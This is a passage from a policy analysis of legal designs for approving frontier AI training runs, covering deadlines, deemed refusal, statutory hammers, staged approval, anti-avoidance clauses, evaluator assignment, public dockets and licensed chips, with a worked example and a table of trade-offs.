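| Deemed refusal, unless the approver goes to court by the deadline and proves its case | Weak, because silence still stops the project without a court's agreement |
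| Deemed approval, unless the approver goes to court by the deadline and proves its case | Strong |

The deemed refusal in the fourth row could survive a looser version of the test. In the Dallas case, three justices would have let a city leave it to the applicant to go to court, partly because a business that needs a licence has a strong incentive to sue. If a court took that view of AI developers, a deemed refusal might stand as long as it led straight to a quick hearing. It would at least give the developer a decision to appeal, unlike a scheme with no deadline. Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the last row, since Commerce would have to persuade a judge before it could suspend a model.

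The *Freedman* test may not apply to training runs. If courts treat training as conduct rather than speech, and a compute threshold as neutral, Congress could choose deemed refusal without meeting the test. Developers could still invoke the constitutional right to due process. Mark and Scher expect this to be a minor obstacle for an approval law, but they advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer whose permission was revoked would have a stronger claim than one still waiting for a first decision.

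Other legal doctrines bear more directly on the events of 2026. Mark and Scher argue that an agency can't set up an approval system for AI on its own authority, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. Their argument supports the Center for American Progress's complaint, but only a court could act on it, and a company has to be willing to sue. Anthropic negotiated, OpenAI complied, and the firm that went to court over the June controls was a customer.

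## Designs that resist procedural evasion

A law can keep unreviewed training runs from starting by treating an approver's missed deadline as a refusal. But on its own, that rule lets the approver block a developer by doing nothing. The remedies below are meant to prevent both problems, mostly by making it hard for anyone to avoid a decision. Each takes time or money or reduces flexibility, and some interfere with one another.

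### A duty to decide, with reasons

Deemed refusal is much fairer to developers if the approver must still decide after the deadline. The developer can't start its run, but its application stays open and the approver must give it a written decision with reasons. A court can order the approver to issue the decision, and the developer can then challenge the reasons. The US chemicals law of 2016 includes the main requirement, that the EPA must still reach a finding after missing its deadline.

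English planning law also lets applicants bypass a council that doesn't decide in time. The council normally has eight weeks to decide on a small building project and thirteen on a major one. After that, the applicant can appeal to a national inspectorate as if the council had refused, and an inspector decides the application.

A duty to decide does little unless someone can enforce it. Mastrodimos (2023) reports that US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. According to Open Casebook, lawsuits over unreasonable delay are very hard to win unless the statute sets a specific deadline for a particular action. An AI law should therefore require a decision within a set number of days, rather than "promptly", which a court would have trouble enforcing.

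US courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a deadline. Some order it to act, while others first weigh its reasons for the delay and its competing priorities. Sylvester (2024) argues that courts should enforce deadlines strictly, and that both supporters and critics of strong agencies have reason to agree. Congress could settle this for AI by requiring courts to order a late agency to decide within, say, 30 days.

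The drawback is a weaker review, because an overworked approver under a court order may refuse with thin reasons or approve in a hurry. The agency in *Certified Safe* could save time without making the review less thorough by certifying data centres in advance for models up to a given security level. Reviewers then wouldn't have to inspect the site after the time limit starts running.

Another problem is how tight to make the deadline. *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, argues that a deadline helps managers monitor their staff only if the staff sometimes miss it. Setting a deadline that tight makes sense for an internal target, but not when missing it has legal consequences. An approver could have both, such as an internal target of 60 days and a legal limit of 90.

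### Sending late cases to someone else

Automatic referral deals with an approver that is overloaded, deadlocked or reluctant to decide. If the approver misses its deadline, the application goes by law to a second body for a decision. Similarly, in the European Union, if national regulators reviewing a medicine together can't settle a dispute within 60 days, the dispute goes to a committee of the European Medicines Agency.

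The second body needs its own reviewers. In the earlier example of four applications, three were undecided on day 90, one of them half reviewed. If all three went to a panel with a single review team, it would finish them on days 120, 180 and 240, the same days as the original office would have. With three teams, the panel could decide the first on day 120 and the others on day 150. Those teams would be idle whenever the original office kept up.

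A court could be the second body. Judges are independent and used to giving reasons, but they would struggle to check a forecast of a model's abilities. A technical panel would be better at that, with a court hearing any appeals. Under either arrangement, the first approver could avoid difficult cases by letting them run late. Publishing the number of referrals would at least expose this.

### Statutory hammers

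Deadlines for individual applications don't help if the agency never writes the rules it needs to judge those applications. To deal with this delay, Congress can use a statutory hammer, a strict rule in the statute that takes effect automatically if the agency hasn't issued its own by a fixed date.

The best-known hammers resulted from a failure to regulate hazardous waste. In 1976, Congress gave the EPA 18 months to write the rules, but the agency missed the deadline and citizens sued. According to Hill (1991), in *An Overview of RCRA*, a guide to the waste law by an EPA lawyer, the rules came out in three parts between February 1980 and July 1982, under court order.

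The court orders had not worked well either. The EPA missed a court deadline of autumn 1980, needed extra time just to report on its progress, and then asked for two more years, which a federal judge in Washington refused in *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981).

Congress responded with the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. Porter (1986), the EPA official who ran the programme, counted 72 deadlines in the new law, 58 of them within two and a half years. He described the hammers as typically more "draconian" than the agency's normal requirements.

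The most important set concerned burying waste or otherwise disposing of it on land. Under the U.S. Code, the EPA had to rank the wastes already on its list and deal with them in three groups:

- The deadline for the first third was 8 August 1988. If the EPA missed it for any waste, companies could put that waste in a landfill or a disposal pond only if the site met the standards for new facilities. The producer also had to certify that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative.
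- The same restrictions would apply to the second third if the EPA had no rule by 8 June 1989.
- After 8 May 1990, companies could not dispose of any listed waste on land if the EPA had still not dealt with it.

Lawyers call the first two soft hammers and the last a hard hammer. The U.S. Code's *Standards applicable to owners and operators of hazardous waste treatment* also let the EPA postpone a ban by up to two years if there wasn't enough capacity to treat the waste. The EPA could also give individual companies up to a year if they had a binding contract to create that capacity.

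Companies that produce waste usually benefit when a regulator is slow, but under the hammers, delay would have left them with a total ban. They therefore had a reason to help the EPA finish a more workable rule.

The hammers seem to have kept the EPA roughly on schedule. The agency's own history, *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, reports no missed deadlines for the wastes that had hammers. The statute gives 1 June 1990 as the date of a rule from the last group, so the EPA was at most a few weeks late. For wastes listed after 1984, Congress set a six-month deadline but no hammer. The EPA missed that deadline, the Environmental Defense Fund sued, and the remaining rules came out in phases between 1991 and 1998.

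This is close to a natural experiment, since the same agency had to do the same sort of work with and without a hammer. The comparison is imperfect because six months is far less than the 45 to 66 months the EPA had for the three groups of older wastes, which were also taking up its staff. Still, a delay of years that ended only after a lawsuit looks a lot like what happened before 1984.

The quality of the rules is harder to judge. A court found fault with part of the rule for the last group, perhaps because the EPA had hurried or because the law was difficult. Strict rules written by Congress can also be blunt. The 1984 law gave operators of existing disposal ponds four years to install double liners and other protections, and Hill reports that this forced more than 90 per cent of the ponds to close. That requirement applied whether or not the EPA acted, so it wasn't strictly a hammer,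 but a hammer can be just as severe.

Legal scholars disagree about using hammers more widely. *Statutory Hammers* (2026) argues that they also protect agencies in court. When a judge strikes down an ordinary rule, the activity goes unregulated, which can look neutral even if Congress wanted it regulated. If the statute contains a hammer, striking down the rule could bring the strict default into force. Sylvester considers hammers but prefers that courts enforce ordinary deadlines.

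A hammer provision for training runs could start with a mild restriction. If the approver had not issued its security rules within a year, developers could train above 10²⁶ operations only in data centres that met a standard written into the statute. After two years without rules, they could not train above 10²⁶ at all. The FRONTIER Act could benefit from a similar provision because it sets no deadline for licensing the first verification firm.

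This would work only if the people who could speed up the rules disliked the default. Developers would dislike it, and so would a president who favoured them. But a president who wanted to stop large training runs could wait for the hard hammer to take effect. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has the same weakness from its first day. A safety valve would limit the damage, though an agency that failed to write rules might also fail to use it.

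### Conditions and staged approval

An approver that can attach conditions doesn't face a take-it-or-leave-it choice between the developer's plan and no run. This is the main effect of the power to amend in Romer and Rosenthal's model. British nuclear regulators attach 36 standard conditions to every site licence. Smith suggests attaching conditions to separate licences for hardware, training and deployment. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need another to train a model in one of them.

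Conditions on approval take time to negotiate and staff to monitor. An approver could also abuse them by making a developer agree to something unrelated to safety. The law should allow only conditions that help the run meet the published standard.

Staged approval lets the approver respond to bad news during a run. The approver permits training up to a set amount of compute, and the developer must stop there until it gets permission to continue. British nuclear regulators use staged approval when an operator brings a new reactor into service. The operator divides the work into stages, and the regulator can forbid it to start the next stage without consent.

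*Certified Safe* already has checkpoints, but its approval covers the whole run unless the Board halts it. Under staged approval, the permission runs out, so the run stops without the Board having to act. That makes a large difference if the Board is slow or has lost its quorum.

The stages should probably get longer as the run proceeds, since scaling laws suggest that a model's improvement depends more on how many times compute doubles than on how much is added. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, the developer might need permission to start and again at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁶. Between these points it could follow a schedule from *Certified Safe*, running small tests very often, medium-sized tests less often and the full set at regular intervals.

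This would require five decisions for one run, or 150 for 30 runs. It would also leave chips idle. *Certified Safe* projected in 2024 that a single model could cost $1 billion to train by 2027. If a run at that price lasts 100 days, each day costs about $10 million, and four three-day stops would add $120 million. The developer could send its test results a few days before each stop to save time, but the approver would then be judging an earlier, slightly less capable version of the model.

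### Anti-avoidance clauses

Counting rules can catch the forms of run splitting and relabelling that legislators know about. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their four techniques are only examples, and that others, such as building software around a model to help it use its abilities, can also make models more capable. A general anti-avoidance clause is meant to cover new methods of evasion that developers devise.

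US merger law requires companies to notify regulators before large mergers. If companies use some arrangement to avoid this, regulators disregard the arrangement and look at the substance of the deal. An AI law could likewise let the approver treat several training efforts as one run if the developer separated them mainly to stay below the threshold.

The developer's motive is hard to prove. Chip reservations and internal budgets might show a single plan, but the best evidence would often come from employees. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers partly for this reason.

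A loosely written clause could also catch a developer that lawfully stays below the threshold by doing a smaller run. The clause should apply only when the separate parts produce much the same model as one large run would have. Britain's general rule against tax abuse is narrow for a similar reason. It covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and tax officials must consult an outside panel before applying it.

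Even a narrow clause makes the law less predictable, so developers should be able to ask the approver in advance whether a project needs permission, and the approver should have to answer by a deadline. This would add to the work of an already busy office.

### Protecting the approver's money and members

Funding an approving agency through fees makes it harder for Congress to weaken the agency through its budget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and the FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992.

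The law that authorises the FDA's fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review applications. This arrangement produced the review deadlines that Carpenter studied. A permanent fee set by a formula in the statute would give AI developers less chance to bargain. *Certified Safe* also notes that approval could be too expensive for small companies and cites proposals to subsidise them.

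Funding a commission through fees doesn't keep its seats filled. A common rule lets commissioners stay after their terms expire until a successor arrives, which helps when a president or the Senate is slow, but not when a president dismisses the members. Congress could also name a senior official to fill a vacancy temporarily, although opponents might argue that this bypasses the president's constitutional power of appointment.

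A commission can prepare for losing its quorum by giving its staff limited powers. Because rate changes take effect by default, FERC authorised its staff in February 2017 to accept filings provisionally, so that customers could get refunds if the commission later objected. An AI commission could let its staff briefly extend an existing permission or pause a run, but not approve a new run.

These protections make the approver less answerable to voters. A commission with a guaranteed income and members who are hard to replace could keep making poor decisions for years. Congress could still change the law, but it would have to pass a bill.

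### Evaluators the developer doesn't choose

If the approver assigns evaluators at random and pays them from a central fund, an evaluator no longer has to please a developer to get its next contract. The experiment in Gujarat is good evidence for this, although it changed several things at once.

Assigning evaluators to developers requires a reasonably large pool of evaluators. If only two firms can test an advanced model, the developer knows it will get one of them, and if both also sell it other services, either could lose business by offending it. The law should ban evaluators from selling a developer other services for a few years before and after an assignment. It should also let the approver match evaluators to the subject, since a random choice could send a specialist in biological weapons to review a data centre's physical security.

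Developers can also fairly object to showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they didn't pick. They would need the right to reject an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but if they could reject one for any reason, they would again be choosing their own evaluator.

An attempt to reform credit ratings shows how easily this remedy can disappear. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of those securities later collapsed. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first and allowed it to choose an alternative. The SEC published its study in 2012 but did not then set up an assignment system, and the law included no consequence that would take effect automatically if the SEC failed to act.

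### A public docket and the right to sue

A docket is the official file of a case. For a training run, it could show the date of the application, the planned compute, every question that stopped the clock, the evaluator's name and the final reasons. A public docket would make it harder for an approver to keep sending frivolous questions, or for officials to apply pressure by telephone. FERC published Danly's complaint about its staff's letters, so outsiders could see that the commission had stopped the clock twice.

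Some of the file would have to stay secret, because a full description of a data centre's defences would help thieves and the model's design would help competitors. *Certified Safe* notes that the FAA keeps aircraft designs confidential and that they are not regularly stolen. The approver could publish dates, questions and reasons while keeping technical details in a closed annex that judges could read. But companies tend to mark too much as confidential, so someone independent should be able to check what they withhold.

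The right to sue, which lawyers call standing, matters most when the developer and the approver both prefer to wait, as in the Klamath dam case. Lawsuits can also expose interference by other parts of government. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), an environmental group sued when a White House budget office delayed the EPA's rules for underground tanks past Congress's deadline. The court ruled that the office had to finish its review in time for the EPA to meet its deadlines.

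Congress can't give everyone the right to sue just by writing it into a statute. In 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that a group of conservationists could not sue because they had not shown a concrete injury of their own, even though the law said that "any person" could. Someone worried about a dangerous model might have the same problem before the developer has trained it. A competitor that had waited for its own permission might have an easier case, and so might a state government.

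A company might also sue just to slow a competitor down. The law could limit this by letting outsiders sue to enforce deadlines and challenge unlawful approvals without automatically pausing the run while the case continues. A judge could still order a pause if the danger seemed serious.

### Chips that stop without a licence

All these remedies depend on a developer obeying the law or on someone noticing that it hasn't. Some researchers want to build part of the enforcement into the chips. A chip would run at full speed only while it had a valid licence, which would have to be renewed every few weeks or after a certain number of operations. If the approver said nothing, the licence would expire and the computation would stop.

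The basic mechanism is a digitally signed licence, a short message that identifies a chip and sets a limit on how much computing it may do. The approver signs the licence with a secret key, and a protected part of the chip checks the signature and counts the operations. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the data centre's staff can load each new licence themselves, but they can't forge one without the key.

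Suppose a run uses 10²⁵ operations a day and each licence lasts 14 days. If the approver stopped responding just after renewing the licences, the run could use at most another 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, even if the developer was determined to continue.

One weakness is that a chip can't easily detect what it is being used for. The same hardware may train a model in the morning and answer a hospital's questions in the afternoon, and an expired licence would stop both. Limiting the high-speed connections between chips might avoid this, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, though some large services need such connections too.

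There are also security problems. Owners keep the chips in their own buildings, so they can try to tamper with them. Anyone who stole the approver's key could issue false licences, and an attacker who disabled the licensing office could halt data centres. Chips that companies have already bought may not have suitable protections, so the law would be weakest in its first years.

The technology doesn't look ready for a law to depend on. In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers reported for the Center for a New American Security that leading chips already had many of the necessary features, but that manufacturers would have to make those features much harder to defeat. Nothing public suggests that any regulator controls AI chips this way yet. Belfield's own plan puts such features after a chip registry and random audits, and he warns that building the institutions around them could take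 years or decades.

He also describes a less drastic method, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the developer's work stays private. This could help find a hidden run but wouldn't stop one, and inspectors would still have to check the chips for tampering.

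### One run under two laws

A hypothetical developer plans a training run of 10²⁷ operations, lasting 100 days and costing $1 billion. Its data centre isn't secure enough to keep out a professional criminal gang. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached that level of security. A proper review would therefore approve the run only if the developer protected the weights better, which it would rather not pay to do.

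| | Weak law | Strong law |
|---|---|---|
| What counts toward the 10²⁶ threshold | Each run separately | All planned and actual compute, with an anti-avoidance clause |
| If the approver is late | Deemed approval after 90 days | No training; a second panel must decide within 45 days |
| Stopping the clock | Whenever the approver asks a question | Once, for up to 30 days |
| The approver's options | Yes or no | Yes, no or yes with conditions |
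| Evaluator | The developer chooses and pays | The approver assigns, and fees pay |
| What permission covers | The whole run | Training up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁶ operations, then the rest |
| Outsiders | No docket and no right to sue | Public docket; anyone with a concrete injury can sue |

Under the weak law, the developer can avoid applying for approval by dividing the run into twelve stages of about 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, each below the threshold. This fails under the strong law because the stages belong to one plan and add up to 10²⁷ operations.

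Suppose the developer applies on the same day as three rivals, and the approver has time to review only one application, chosen at random. Under the weak law, there is a 75 per cent chance that the run starts on day 90 with no review and the old security. Under the strong law, an overdue application goes to the second panel, and the developer gets an answer by day 135, or by day 165 if the approver has paused the clock. The developer therefore can't use the queue to avoid review. The wait could be expensive if its chips sat idle, so it would have to apply about five and a half months before it wanted to start.

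If the approver does reach the application in time, the weak law still lets the developer hire a friendly evaluator, who calls the security adequate. The approver doesn't have the staff to check. Under the strong law, an assigned evaluator is much more likely to report the problem.

Even under the weak law, the approver might learn of the problem, perhaps from a newspaper. But it can only accept the plan or refuse a billion-dollar run that it thinks would be useful, so it may well accept. Under the strong law, it approves the run on condition that the developer fixes the security first.

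On day 40 of training, at 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the model proves far more capable than the developer predicted. The approver needs 60 days to study the results. Under the weak law, training continues during the review and finishes on day 100, just as the approver reaches its decision. Under the strong law, training stops because the developer's permission has run out.

Even under the strong law, the approver still faces pressure at that point. By then the developer has spent $400 million, and leaving its chips idle for 60 days could cost another $600 million, although it could use some of them for other work. A published safety standard would help the approver resist the argument that so much money shouldn't be wasted.

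Finally, the president dismisses the commissioners who want to keep the run on hold. Nobody is then left to halt it under the weak law, while under the strong law it stays stopped until the president appoints replacements, who approve it on their first day. The docket records what happened and someone might sue, but if the new commissioners give plausible reasons, the dismissal has worked. Under either law, the developer could also have trained the model abroad, unless Congress had barred the sale of models trained without permission.

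### Manoeuvres, remedies and conflicts

None of these remedies can force Congress to vote on an approval bill. The others in the table below apply once a law exists.

| Manoeuvre | Main remedy | Where it conflicts with another remedy or aim |
|---|---|---|
| A committee never schedules the bill | Discharge petition in the House | Members must defy their leaders |
| The agency never writes its rules | Statutory hammer | **Conflict:** a fixed date can force out poor rules, and an agency that likes the default has no reason to act |
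| The approver lets its deadline pass | Deemed refusal with a duty to decide; automatic referral | **Conflict:** a firm deadline leaves less time for a thorough review |
| The approver keeps stopping the clock | One pause of limited length; public docket | **Conflict:** reviewers may need a second round of answers |
| The developer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | Approval with conditions | **Conflict:** negotiating conditions uses up the time before the deadline |
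| The developer splits or relabels its run | Full counting of compute; anti-avoidance clause | **Conflict:** a broad clause makes it harder to know in advance who must apply |
| Training continues after a worrying result | Staged approval | **Conflict:** each stage adds a decision, so more deadlines fall on the same staff |
| Congress cuts the approver's budget | Fee funding | **Conflict:** fees that need renewal give developers influence over the approver |
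| Seats stay empty | Members serve until replaced; limited powers for staff | **Conflict:** voters have less control over the approver |
| The president dismisses members | Public docket; lawsuits | Only a partial answer, since replacements can approve the run |
| The developer picks a lenient evaluator | Assignment by the approver | **Conflict:** random assignment may send the wrong specialist |
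| Officials apply pressure in private | Public docket | **Conflict:** openness can expose security details and trade secrets |
| The developer and approver agree to wait | Standing for third parties | **Conflict:** rivals can use lawsuits to delay acceptable runs |
| The developer trains in secret | Chip audits now; licensed chips if they mature | **Conflict:** an approver's silence could also shut down ordinary services |
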